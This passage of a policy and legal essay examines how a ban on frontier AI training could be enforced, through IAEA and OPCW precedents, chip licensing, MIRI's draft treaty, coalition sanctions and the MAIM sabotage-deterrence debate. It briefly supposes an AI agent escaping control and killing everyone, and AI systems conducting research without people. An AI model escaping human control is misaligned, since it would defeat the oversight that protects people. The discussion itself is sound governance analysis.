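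### North Korea and Iran

In 1992, IAEA inspectors found that North Korea's account of its plutonium did not match their samples. North Korea refused them access to two more sites, and then refused the special inspection that the Director General requested in February 1993. On March 12, it gave notice that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA Board found it non-compliant on April 1 and, as the IAEA recounts, referred the case to the Security Council. On May 11, the Council did little more than invite North Korea to comply. According to the United Nations, the United States persuaded North Korea on June 11 to suspend its withdrawal, one day before it was due to take effect.

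A 1994 agreement with the United States froze North Korea's reactor but collapsed in late 2002. On January 10, 2003, North Korea again announced its withdrawal, this time "with immediate effect," according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group. It argued that it had already served all but a day of its notice ten years earlier. The Board referred the case to the Security Council a second time on February 12. *U.N. Security Council Takes Up North Korea Nuclear Issue* reports that the Council's president said legal experts would study the report first and he could not predict how long they would need. Kerr's *North Korea Restarts Reactor; IAEA Sends Resolution to UN* reports that about two weeks after the referral, North Korea restarted a reactor that could produce roughly one bomb's worth of plutonium a year. The Council imposed no sanctions for the nuclear program until North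 Korea tested a bomb in October 2006.

Iran's case began in 2002 with allegations that it was building undeclared nuclear facilities. The Board found Iran non-compliant on September 24, 2005, but put off reporting it to the Council. Russia and China abstained, according to leaked tallies in the Acronym Institute's *IAEA Resolution on Iran's 'non compliance' with NPT safeguards, September 24, 2005* (2005). The United States and the Europeans then backed a Russian attempt to negotiate with Iran. A major reason was to win Russian and Chinese support for a referral, according to an Arms Control Association article from the time, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*. Russia and China both voted to report Iran on February 4, 2006. The Council ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium that July and imposed sanctions in December.

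The next referral took much longer. On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's Board found Iran non-compliant because it had failed for years to cooperate over nuclear material at undeclared sites (*NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*, 2025). It also found, as in paragraph 19, that the Agency could not rule out diversion. The Board again put off the report. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, the United States joined in, and Iran then kept inspectors out of the damaged sites.

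The four governments that sponsored the eventual referral acknowledged in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026) that the Board had a "mandatory obligation" to report but had repeatedly deferred doing so to give Iran time. On June 10, 2026, in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the Board cited its earlier finding but still did not send the report. It referred the case on September 9, 454 days after the finding. In 2005 and 2006, the time between finding and referral was 133 days.

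| Date | Board's decision | For–against–abstaining | Russia and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1, 1993 | North Korea non-compliant, referred | 28–2–4 | Russia for, China against |
| February 12, 2003 | North Korea in further non-compliance, referred | 31–0–2 | Russia abstained, China for |
| September 24, 2005 | Iran non-compliant, referral postponed | 22–1–12 | Both abstained |
| February 4, 2006 | Iran referred | 27–3–5 | Both for |
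| June 12, 2025 | Iran non-compliant, referral postponed | 19–3–11 | Both against |
| September 9, 2026 | Iran referred | 23–3–8 | Both against |

Of the first three referrals, only the one in 2006 led to binding orders within a year, and it was the only one that both Russia and China had supported on the Board. Three cases prove little, but the explanation is simple. The other governors could outvote Russia and China on the Board, but either country could veto binding orders in the Council. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) judged new Council action unlikely because both countries opposed the latest referral. They had joined Iran in a statement that the referral "lacks a legal basis." UN sanctions on Iran had already returned in 2025 through a procedure in an earlier nuclear deal.

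### How the chemical weapons body went around a veto

The main objection to this model is that a treaty body could prove a state had broken the ban and then have to refer the case to the Security Council, where the violator's protector has a veto. Members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) faced this problem with Syria and found a partial solution.

The OPCW carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Syria joined in 2013 after a sarin attack near Damascus. At first its investigators could establish whether chemical weapons had been used in Syria, but not who had used them. In 2015, the Security Council created a joint UN and OPCW team to identify those responsible. The team blamed the Syrian government for several attacks, including one with sarin on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed three attempts to renew the team's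 mandate that October and November, and the inquiry ended.

On June 27, 2018, the OPCW's members voted 82 to 24 to create their own team to identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks. The decision required two-thirds of the votes cast. Russia objected that only the UN Security Council could assign blame, but it had no veto at the OPCW. In April 2020, the team concluded that the Syrian air force had carried out three chemical attacks in March 2017. Syria then missed a 90-day deadline to declare its remaining weapons. On April 21, 2021, members voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's rights to vote and hold office there. In 2023, they recommended that all members stop supplying Syria with certain chemicals and production equipment.

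This is good evidence that a treaty body can establish the facts despite a veto in the Council, as long as a large majority of the body's members want to know them. It is much weaker evidence that such a body can enforce anything. The OPCW could withhold little that Syria's leaders needed. Syria lost its vote there, but it was already ignoring the organization's demands, and the government that had carried out the attacks stayed in power until rebels overthrew it in December 2024.

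### What an AI body could withhold

An AI body might have more to withhold, because a large training run needs chips that few companies can make. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) takes the nuclear and chemical weapons regimes as models for inspection, but also proposes a global register of chips, identity checks on buyers, and limits that manufacturers build into the hardware. Under one such limit, offline licensing, a chip performs a set amount of computation and then needs a new license to continue. If a developer broke the rules, the licensing authority could refuse to renew the license and the chips would stop.

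*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes a stronger version in which members hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure and any one of them can halt development by withholding its key. A single member could then impose enforcement, whereas in the Security Council a single permanent member can block it. This would be fast but open to abuse, since a government could shut down a rival's lawful projects during an unrelated quarrel. A two-thirds vote, as in the OPCW, would be slower but safer, and would probably make states more willing to join.

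The legal basis is much firmer for such penalties than for a strike. A member that accepted licensed chips would have agreed beforehand to lose access to them if it broke the rules. Switching them off would then breach no obligation toward that member and would not require the Council's permission. The penalty should still be limited to the developer's cluster where possible, because hospitals and banks may run on the same kind of chip.

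MIRI's draft treaty also has a technical body and inspections, but the treaty itself would authorize Protective Actions, such as military strikes, in response to serious violations. This bypasses the Council in the treaty's text but not in practice. Governments have contemplated far milder measures, such as the institution for verification and convening that the Finnish president suggested in a 2026 call.

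Control over chips has large gaps. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that some of their mechanisms, particularly those that require hardware changes, are not ready. Chips sold before the treaty would have no lock, and refusing to sell more would not stop a violator that already had enough of them. A state that makes its own advanced chips could leave out the lock. This would be a particular problem with the leading AI powers, whose cheating would matter most.

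Another reply to the objection is to keep the Council but have it vote before any case arises. *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* discusses generic resolutions that would not affect states in good standing. Under such a resolution, a later finding by the treaty body would trigger sanctions or wider inspections without another vote. A permanent member could still veto the resolution, but it would not know which ally it might be protecting. The definition of a violation would also matter much more, because the treaty body's majority would in effect be deciding on the penalty.

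### Leaving the treaty

A member that expects a finding against it may prefer to leave the treaty. Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows a state to withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. The state must explain its decision to the other parties and the Security Council, but it does not need their approval. Only North Korea has used the article. The United States and other parties dispute that the withdrawal was valid, but North Korea has still built a nuclear arsenal.

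Iran could be the next state to leave the NPT. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) described an intense debate in Tehran that November. Later that month, a senior member of parliament said several withdrawal bills were ready and awaiting the authorities' decision, according to RIA Novosti's *Иран подготовил несколько законопроектов о выходе из ДНЯО, заявил депутат* (2026).

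A ban on AI agents would have the same weakness. A member could spend years lawfully buying chips and training engineers, then give notice and begin a prohibited training run the day after it left. It would have met every obligation while it was a member, so it would have the same legal status as State N but be better prepared.

Proposals set different notice periods for withdrawal because they address different dangers. The MIRI draft requires twelve months to protect the members that stay. Finke recommends four. He is mainly concerned that a state outside the agreement might catch up, and that members would then need to leave in time to stay ahead. He bases the figure on the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far, which took about four months. If no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, he would omit the withdrawal clause.

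Twelve months is better for enforcement. In both Iranian cases, more than four months passed between the Board's finding and its referral to the Council, so a member under Finke's clause could have withdrawn before the referral. Even twelve months would have been too short in the second case.

A treaty could also restrict what a departing state may do. It could suspend the right to withdraw while an investigation is open. The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons has a comparable rule for wartime. A state that is fighting when its withdrawal notice expires remains bound until the conflict ends. A treaty could also keep inspections and license requirements in force for any chips the state acquired as a member. Security Council resolution 1887 of 2009 provides some precedent. It encouraged nuclear suppliers to reserve the right to take back equipment from a buyer that ended its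 inspection agreement. It also affirmed that a state that leaves the Non-Proliferation Treaty remains responsible for earlier violations.

The strictest option is to omit an exit clause. Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state generally cannot leave a treaty that is silent on withdrawal, unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. But Finke argues that governments will want a plausible way out because their view of AI may change quickly, and that a state without one is more likely to cheat. A state might also refuse to join such a treaty, and inspectors would then know even less about it.

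Obligations on chips that continue after a government leaves the treaty look like the best compromise. The government could still leave, but it could not use equipment it had obtained through membership in ways the treaty prohibits. The rule would not cover the engineers' knowledge or trained models they had already copied.

### State N before the treaty body

State N never signed the treaty, so it can ignore most of this process. Inspectors have no right to enter, and the body cannot find the state in breach of obligations it does not have. The IAEA has the same difficulty with India, Israel and Pakistan, which belong to the Agency but never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accept inspections only at particular sites. All three built nuclear weapons, but none is among the six states that Carlson lists as reported to the Council for non-compliance.

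The body could still tell the Security Council what it knew. Article III.B.4 of the IAEA Statute requires the Agency to notify the Council when its work raises questions within the Council's competence, even if no state has broken an agreement. The IAEA Board cited both that article and Article XII.C in its findings against Iran. An AI treaty could give its body the same duty and let the body's staff gather evidence about states outside the treaty from satellite images and chip sales.

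Suppose it does, and that on day 37 the government that discovered the training run takes its evidence to the treaty body before going to the Council. The staff check the evidence against their chip register and find that a reseller cannot account for several hundred chips. They ask to visit the data center, and State N again offers a guided tour in two months. On day 58, the staff report that a prohibited run is probably under way but that they cannot confirm its size. On day 65, the governing board votes to notify the Council.

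The treaty body's findings give some independent confirmation to the elected Council members who wanted it, and State N's protector can no longer dismiss the case as one rival's intelligence. But the sponsors who went directly to the Council already had enough votes by day 60, and the protector can still veto the resolution despite the better evidence.

Its own penalties do not help much either, because State N has no membership rights to suspend, receives no assistance, and already cannot buy chips from members. However, if the reseller's chips had a hardware lock that needed a new license every 90 days, the authority could refuse to renew and stop the run by day 90 without entering State N or asking for its consent. If the chips are older and have no lock, the developer still has 85 days of computing left when the notification reaches the Council, where the protector can veto any response.

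## The case for enforcement by a coalition of willing states

State N's opponents could avoid a Security Council veto by acting as a coalition of willing states, without asking the Council for permission. The governments that control the supply of AI chips and host the leading developers would agree among themselves on what to prohibit, then act together against anyone who broke the prohibition.

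Such a coalition could be small. As MIRI points out, Nvidia designs most AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes them on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. If the United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands refused to supply a country, it would struggle to assemble a large modern cluster from new chips, even if other governments objected to the refusal. Exporters of nuclear technology have worked this way for half a century. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, seven of them, including the United States and the Soviet Union, agreed on conditions for their sales without signing a treaty or giving buyers a vote. Their Nuclear Suppliers Group now has 48 members. Pakistan still built a bomb with the help of smuggled parts, so controlling supply makes a project harder but doesn't always prevent it.

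Several states acting together may also be less likely to abuse their power than one state acting alone. The United States and China have separate intelligence services, and each would gain from exposing a false accusation by the other. If both concluded that State N was training a general AI agent, few governments could dismiss the charge as a pretext. But this check works only if neither country can use force without the other's agreement, and the most detailed proposal for a coalition does not require that.

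### The coalition in the MIRI draft

In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China lead the coalition and are initially the only members of its Executive Council. They decide by consensus, approve short-notice inspections, and appoint the head of the Coalition Technical Body, which tracks chips and monitors training. Either country can veto that body's decisions. Other parties may join the Council's discussions by invitation but have no vote. Both countries also run their own verification programs, and the technical body must share everything it learns with them. Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement on the grounds that it reflects who leads in AI and that a small council can change the rules quickly.

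Taiwan needs special treatment, because it makes most of the chips and China would not accept it as a party. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement that covers its nuclear activities. Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty but says it follows the treaty's principles, and it admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States.

The draft would deny non-member states AI chips and chipmaking equipment. Members would have to "assist, or not impede" reasonable measures against AI projects in those states. According to MIRI's May 2026 summary, this does not oblige any member to enforce the ban on non-members, so the coalition would depend on states that volunteer, as the Security Council does.

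An earlier version looked much more like a UN agency. MIRI's president, Nate Soares, and Eliezer Yudkowsky published a book in 2025, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and its website carries *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. The introduction concedes that the writers are "not well-versed in international law." The paper followed in November 2025 and changed who would be in charge:

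| | Book version | Paper |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Council | Fifteen members: the five permanent members of the Security Council and ten elected states | The United States and China, with room for more |
| Council decisions | Mostly by majority, with no veto | By consensus, so each member has a veto |
| Role of the other parties | Annual conference that sets policy, one vote each | Review conference every three years |
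| Amendments | Any party can block one | The Executive Council adopts them by consensus |
| Regular budget | All parties pay | Council members pay |

The later design is more realistic about what Washington and Beijing would accept, but other countries would have to concede far more. A country that joined could be bound by amendments that only two governments had approved. This arrangement may be permanent, since the 2026 summary describes the Council as "initially and perhaps ultimately" consisting of the United States and China.

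### When a member could use force

Article XII of the draft, on Protective Actions, begins by invoking self-defence, which a state acting alone would also have to claim. It then allows any party to act if it has "credible evidence" that a state or other actor is developing, or is about to develop, superintelligence in breach of the agreement. The Executive Council may recommend Protective Actions after finding a violation, but a party can act without the Council's recommendation or approval.

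The target can be a party or a non-party. Read literally, this does not quite work for State N, which cannot breach an agreement it never joined. But the intention is clear enough, because State N's developer is exceeding the training limits, which the draft treats as an attempt to build superintelligence.

Force is supposed to be a last resort. Trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council should normally come first, but the draft lists these only as examples, so a member could impose a visa ban and never go to the Council. It could also skip every earlier step in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations." A training run that will finish in a few months is time-sensitive almost by definition, so this exception could easily cover most cases.

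The draft bars members from using a Protective Action as a pretext for regime change, taking resources or acquiring territory. This responds to one lesson of Iraq, where disarmament alone would not have ended the sanctions. The draft also prohibits "permanent occupation," but not temporary occupation. Members must minimize harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements." The law of armed conflict is stricter because it allows attacks only on military objectives, and a data center that trains a commercial model is normally a civilian object. Attacking one could therefore be unlawful even if the government had a good reason to go to war.

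The acting state has to publish a statement that explains its purpose, names the targets and sets the conditions for stopping, but it can wait until "security permits." A state that carries out covert sabotage might therefore never publish one. Scher and colleagues cite Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010, as a precedent for Protective Actions. Neither the United States nor Israel, the two countries reportedly responsible, has officially acknowledged the operation.

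The action must end when the coalition certifies that the project has stopped, when the target gives up or destroys the relevant hardware, or when the acting state decides that the threat is over. Afterwards the Executive Council reviews whether the action was necessary, proportionate and properly targeted. If not, it can call for sanctions on the acting state, among other measures.

The review is the weakest part of the later draft. The Council needs consensus, and the text makes no exception for a member whose own conduct is under review. If the United States or China bombed State N, the Council could not find the strike unjustified unless the attacker agreed. In the version from *If Anyone Builds It*, fourteen other members could outvote the attacker, and the Council also had to report to the conference of all parties. The paper dropped both safeguards. It kept the rest of Article XII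 almost word for word but replaced "shall" with the present tense. Treaties normally use "shall" to mark an obligation, so the change could help a government argue that it had broken no promise.

MIRI's 2026 summary describes a slightly more cautious article than the one in the draft. In the summary's version, members may use force only in emergencies or after "exhausting the alternatives," whereas the draft requires only that they try something else first. The summary also describes the agreement as acknowledging a right to attack AI facilities, while the draft "authorizes" such attacks. This may just be loose paraphrase, since MIRI calls the summary informal. But the distinction between acknowledging and authorizing matters in law, because a treaty can acknowledge a right that states already have under the UN Charter but cannot give its members a new right against a country that never signed.

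### Whether members can consent to force in advance

Members can waive many of their rights against one another. Under the draft, they promise not to treat a proper Protective Action as aggression and not to retaliate. If one member disables another's cluster under agreed rules, the target has consented to it. Under the 2001 articles on state responsibility by the International Law Commission, the UN body that codifies international law, valid consent makes an act lawful if the act stays within the limits of that consent.

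Lawyers disagree about whether advance consent can make military force lawful when the government objects at the time of the attack. Supporters argue that a state that can invite foreign troops now should also be able to consent to a future intervention, and that without such consent no government could credibly guarantee its future compliance. Opponents reply that the ban on aggression is a peremptory norm, a rule so basic that states cannot contract out of it, and that a treaty conflicting with such a norm is void. They add that the UN Charter would prevail over the treaty anyway under Article 103. On a middle view, advance consent is valid until the government revokes it. Revoking it may breach the treaty, but any later attack would still be unlawful.

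The 1960 Treaty of Guarantee for Cyprus shows what can go wrong. Britain, Greece and Turkey each reserved the right to "take action" with the sole aim of restoring the island's constitutional order. In 1974, after a coup backed by the Greek junta, Turkey invoked the treaty and invaded. Greece and Cyprus denied that "action" included armed force. The Security Council demanded an end to foreign military intervention, but Turkish troops are still there. The treaty limited the purpose of intervention, much as the MIRI draft does, but nobody could make Turkey leave after it had achieved that purpose.

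African governments have been more cautious with a similar power. The African Union's founding act allows the Union to intervene in a member state to stop war crimes, genocide or crimes against humanity if the assembly of members decides to. In December 2015, the Union's peace and security council approved a force of 5,000 for Burundi, whose government called it an invasion force. The assembly declined to send the troops without Burundi's agreement. Every government involved had accepted the power to intervene in advance, but they were unwilling to use it when the government concerned refused.

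The African Union's clause is also easier to defend than the MIRI draft's, because it lists specific crimes and requires a collective decision before any intervention. Under the later MIRI draft, a member would consent to attack by any other member, based on the attacker's own assessment of the evidence, for breaking rules that two governments could tighten after it joined. Courts would probably struggle to treat that as real consent to a particular strike. They would be more likely to accept a treaty that allowed force only against registered data centers and required a prior vote that excluded the attacker and the target.

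### Outsiders, Article 53 and countermeasures

Members can promise one another not to object to an attack on State N, but State N has not waived its rights under the Charter, including the right to defend itself and to ask its allies for help. If it is unlawful for each of ten states to bomb State N, an agreement among them does not make it lawful.

A coalition might try to claim the status of a regional organization. Chapter VIII of the Charter encourages such organizations to settle local disputes, and Article 53 allows the Security Council to use them for enforcement. But under the same article, "no enforcement action shall be taken" by regional bodies without the Council's authorization. A coalition of the United States, China and chip producers on three continents would hardly be regional, and even if it qualified, it would still need the Council's authorization, which any permanent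 member could veto.

Article 53 has proved less strict in practice about measures short of force. In 1960 the Organization of American States (OAS) broke off diplomatic relations and restricted trade with the Dominican Republic, whose dictator had tried to have Venezuela's president killed. The Soviet Union wanted the Security Council to approve the sanctions, which would have confirmed that they needed its approval. The Council merely took note of them, and regional bodies have since imposed many sanctions without seeking its approval. West African states have also sent troops without prior authorization, notably to Liberia in 1990, and the Council commended their efforts two years later. But Liberia was in a civil war and its government had largely collapsed, whereas State N has a functioning government that would object.

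Countermeasures are more useful, but only against parties to the ban. Before suspending a trade agreement with a party that violated the ban, the others would have to call on it to comply. Their response would have to be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible, and it could never involve force.

The law is less clear on whether a state can take countermeasures over a breach that has not injured it in particular. The International Law Commission left the question open in 2001. Western governments have since taken actions that are hard to justify unless such countermeasures are lawful, above all in 2022, when they immobilized roughly $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves after its invasion of Ukraine. A treaty could remove most of the doubt by stating that each member owes compliance with the ban to all the others and listing the permitted responses. None of this would justify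 countermeasures against State N, which has committed no breach.

### What earlier coalitions claimed

Coalitions have used force without authorization from the UN Security Council. The closest parallel to stopping shipments of AI chips is the quarantine of Cuba in October 1962, because the United States intercepted equipment that one sovereign state was lawfully sending to another. The Organization of American States recommended, by nineteen votes to none, that its members take measures, including armed force, to keep Soviet missiles out of Cuba, and US warships took up positions the next day.

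The State Department's lawyers relied on the OAS vote rather than self-defence, partly because they feared that other governments would copy a self-defence claim based on weapons that had not been fired. They argued that Article 53 did not apply because the OAS had only recommended the quarantine, and "enforcement action" meant compulsory action. They also argued that the Security Council had in effect permitted the quarantine by discussing the crisis without ordering the United States to stop. This last argument is very weak, since the United States could have vetoed such an order. The Soviet Union called the quarantine piracy, and Ghana and Egypt disputed its legality in the Council. Soviet ships carrying weapons still turned back, and the Council never voted on the matter.

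NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in 1999 to stop attacks on Kosovo's Albanians, without authorization from the UN Security Council. Its members did not agree on a legal theory. Britain argued that states could use force, exceptionally, to avert a humanitarian catastrophe, and Belgium made a similar argument to the International Court of Justice. Several governments cited earlier resolutions in which the Council had found a threat to the peace. Some months before the bombing, Germany's foreign minister had insisted that the case must not become a precedent.

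Russia proposed a resolution demanding an end to the bombing and lost by twelve votes to three. The vote was a political success for NATO, but it did not establish a legal right to intervene. In 2000, the Group of 77, which represents more than 130 developing countries, rejected humanitarian intervention, saying it had no basis in the UN Charter. An independent commission that included the South African judge Richard Goldstone called the campaign "illegal but legitimate". The phrase has stuck because it describes the position of many governments, which sympathized with the aim but did not accept that a coalition could authorize itself.

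Britain set out its theory more precisely in April 2018, when it joined the United States and France in striking three sites in Syria after a chemical attack on Douma. It listed three conditions: convincing evidence of extreme humanitarian distress, no practicable alternative to force, and a response limited to what was necessary and proportionate. The United States published no comparable argument under international law, and France mainly stressed that Syria had broken its obligations on chemical weapons. A Russian resolution condemning the strikes got three votes in favor and eight against, with four abstentions.

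The three governments struck a week after the attack, before international inspectors had reached the site. Almost five years later, in January 2023, the OPCW's investigators concluded that the Syrian air force was responsible, which confirmed the coalition's judgment. A coalition against AI could cite this as proof that waiting for certainty is a mistake, but people had already died in Douma, and Syria had accepted a treaty banning the weapons. State N has accepted no such treaty and no one has died there, so the coalition would be acting on a prediction. Its action would not meet the British conditions, because there is no humanitarian distress to relieve.

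The United States launched the Proliferation Security Initiative in May 2003, five months after Spanish forces boarded a ship carrying North Korean missiles to Yemen. The United States had found no legal ground to keep the cargo, so it let the shipment go. Members of the initiative promise to stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction and related materials, but only in ways that their own laws and international law allow. They search ships in their own ports, refuse overflight to suspect aircraft and ask flag states for permission to board ships at sea.

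The United States has made that permission much faster to obtain. Its 2004 agreement with Liberia, which has one of the world's largest shipping registries, lets the United States assume consent if Liberia does not answer a request within two hours. More than 100 states have endorsed the initiative. China has stayed out and questioned its legality, and North Korea called South Korea's decision to join in 2009 a declaration of war. But the initiative has provoked much less opposition than the intervention in Kosovo did, probably because it does not override a state's rights without that state's consent.

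### What a coalition could lawfully do now

The distinction between members and outsiders gives fairly clear answers for most measures:

| Measure | Against a member that cheats | Against State N |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to export chips, software or services | Lawful | Lawful unless a trade agreement forbids it; the security exception may help |
| Freezing state assets | Probably lawful as a countermeasure | Doubtful |
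| Searching cargo in a member's own port | Lawful | Lawful, subject to trade and transit commitments |
| Boarding a ship with the flag state's consent | Lawful | Lawful |
| Boarding without that consent | Unlawful, except on narrow grounds | Unlawful, except on narrow grounds |
| Erasing a model remotely | Possibly lawful under the treaty or as a countermeasure | Probably unlawful intervention |
| Bombing a data center | Disputed, even with advance consent | Unlawful without Council authorization or a valid claim of self-defence |

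Boarding ships would matter less for AI than for missiles, because chips are small and valuable and usually travel by air. The 160 H100s that could reach the draft's training limit in 150 days fit into twenty standard servers, which one cargo plane could carry. A coalition would do better to control sales at the factory and persuade transit states to search freight at their airports.

A coalition of chip suppliers is already forming, although for another purpose. In November 2026, the United States, India and eight other countries signed a declaration on securing AI supply chains (Deccan Chronicle, *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026). The signatories include Japan, South Korea, Britain and the United Arab Emirates, and a US official expected Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden to sign within days (박, *미국, 中 견제용 'AI 공급망 보호' 협정 동맹국들과 체결*, 2026).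 The signatories promised to do more to keep sensitive AI technology from hostile actors. The declaration creates five working groups but imposes no immediate trade restrictions (Radar Digital, *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*, 2026).

This group could control much of the chip supply, but it is directed against China, which the MIRI draft needs as a joint leader. In the same week, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for US companies to stay ahead. A coalition without China could still deny chips to State N, but it could not credibly claim to enforce a worldwide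 ban while its members raced against China.

The US and Chinese governments have made some progress together. In September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*), and in November they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Neither agreement limits training, but the incident channel resembles the second stage of MIRI's proposed path, in which senior officials set up secure communications before anyone negotiates such limits. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both countries. *The Manhattan Trap* reaches a similar conclusion, but the two governments evidently do not accept it yet.

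### State N and the coalition

Suppose they change their minds, and a coalition on the MIRI model exists when a member's intelligence service discovers State N's training run on day 30. The service can share its evidence with a few other agencies in confidence, without preparing a public case. By day 40, the American and Chinese services agree that the run is probably above the limit. In the previous scenario, the treaty body did not reach a similar view until day 58.

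The Executive Council asks State N for an explanation, and State N again offers a tour in two months. On day 45, the members impose sanctions. Their exporters stop serving the developer, their banks stop lending to it, and they refuse visas to its engineers. These steps are mostly lawful. The United States and China together account for about two-fifths of the world economy, so State N's government might well decide that one AI model is not worth the cost. Sanctions are the coalition's best chance of success, and they require no new legal authority.

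If State N holds out, cutting off its supplies will not stop the run in time, because few of the developer's chips will break. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, problems with the chips or their memory interrupted training about 220 times in 54 days. At that rate, a cluster of 300 H100s would have about nine such interruptions in the 120 days after State N's project came to light, few enough that the developer could manage without spare parts.

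The permanent member that protects State N may also belong to the coalition. If that member is the United States or China, the Executive Council cannot even call for joint sanctions. Article XII would still let another member attack, and commits the protector not to retaliate. If the protector has also promised in a separate treaty to defend State N, it has to break one of the two promises. A protector outside the coalition has made no promise to stand aside and could lawfully help State N resist an unlawful attack.

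A member that chose to strike could destroy the data center by day 60, with 90 days of training still to go. The coalition would have given it better intelligence and probably more political support than it could have found alone. But its only remaining legal justification would be self-defence, and it would have to prove that claim to the same standard as a state acting alone.

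## The case for one state acting alone

A government that claims self-defence, alone or with partners, first decides for itself whether it meets the conditions and answers to others only afterwards.

### Why a state might refuse to wait

This freedom matters most if one completed project could do irreversible harm. Suppose a government estimates a one-in-a-thousand chance that State N's agent will escape control and kill everyone. With about eight billion people alive, the expected loss is eight million lives, while a night strike on a single building might kill a few dozen people. The agent might also work as intended and give State N lasting military dominance. In either case, the government may not get a second chance to act, and few leaders would let a UN vote decide whether their citizens survive.

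The calculation leaves out the risk that the strike starts a war. It also justifies an attack on almost any project that anyone fears, even when the attacking government's estimate is baseless.

*Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough* (Yudkowsky, 2023), published in *Time* magazine, is the best-known appeal for this kind of resolve. Yudkowsky proposed a worldwide halt to large training runs and a limit on computation that would fall over the years. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of chips, he wanted governments to fear the breach more than a war and to be willing to bomb the site. He also asked nuclear-armed allies to accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" if that would make large training runs less likely. Yudkowsky had a group of allies in mind, but the same reasoning applies to a single state.

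In a later essay, *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he explained that he meant lawful force. He describes such force as predictable, avoidable and limited to a short list of known sources, as when a state jails people who refuse to pay their taxes. If North Korea stole chips and built an unmonitored data center, he would have diplomats warn the country to shut it down or see it destroyed with conventional weapons. He would carry out the threat even though North Korea has around 50 nuclear bombs, because he doubts it would use them.

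A clear warning would give the target a chance to comply, and would probably make other governments more willing to accept a strike. But to be lawful, a police force needs authority over the people it polices as well as predictable rules. Taxpayers are subject to a legislature and courts, whereas North Korea has never accepted American or Chinese authority over its computing. Yudkowsky describes how a good law would operate, but no such law yet binds states outside the treaty.

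### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, expect states to attack rival AI projects with or without a treaty. Like Katzke and Futerman, they expect rivals to attack a bid for superintelligence before it succeeds, whether or not its owner could control the system. They argue that this prospect should persuade governments to hold back from making such a bid. They call the situation mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

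Hendrycks and his co-authors give an example of an escalation ladder that starts with espionage. States would then steal models or covertly degrade training, for instance by making chips fail more often. The next steps are open cyberattacks on data centers and power plants, then missiles, and finally threats to assets unrelated to AI. They think missiles would probably be unnecessary. To keep the standoff stable, they want states to explain in advance what would provoke them, build data centers far from cities, and let inspectors confirm which sites only run consumer services.

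MAIM is meant to deter only "destabilizing" AI projects, not to ban general AI agents. Its three authors consider a voluntary moratorium unworkable, and their main concern is a "recursion," in which AI systems carry out AI research without people. State N's modest training run might not count as destabilizing. The authors also offer no legal basis for the attacks they describe. Nuclear deterrence had less need of one, because a state that threatens only to retaliate can rely on its right to respond to an attack, whereas under MAIM the deterring state strikes first.

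Most critics have questioned whether the threat would work. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that a missile launch is unmistakable, while AI progress is gradual and hard to observe from abroad. A rival might not believe the threat, because governments see training a model as normal and bombing a data center as outrageous. The rival could also make threats of its own; in 2018, for example, the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons.

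MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that sabotage mostly just delays development. Developers can restore the last good copy of a model, and even Stuxnet probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. MIRI also considers the proposal circular, because states would need inspections to know when to attack but could obtain them only by threatening to attack. MIRI prefers to draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture or concentration of chips.

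Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, replied that most of these dangers come from racing toward superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They expected a recursion to take months or years, which would leave time to disrupt it. They argued that a somewhat vague red line can still deter, and that sabotage that only slows a project is also a warning to its owner of worse to come. When political scientists at RAND called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive," Hendrycks and Khoja answered that this "mistakes self-defense for aggression," since the bid for dominance can itself count as an act of war. They expected norms to change once governments understood the danger.

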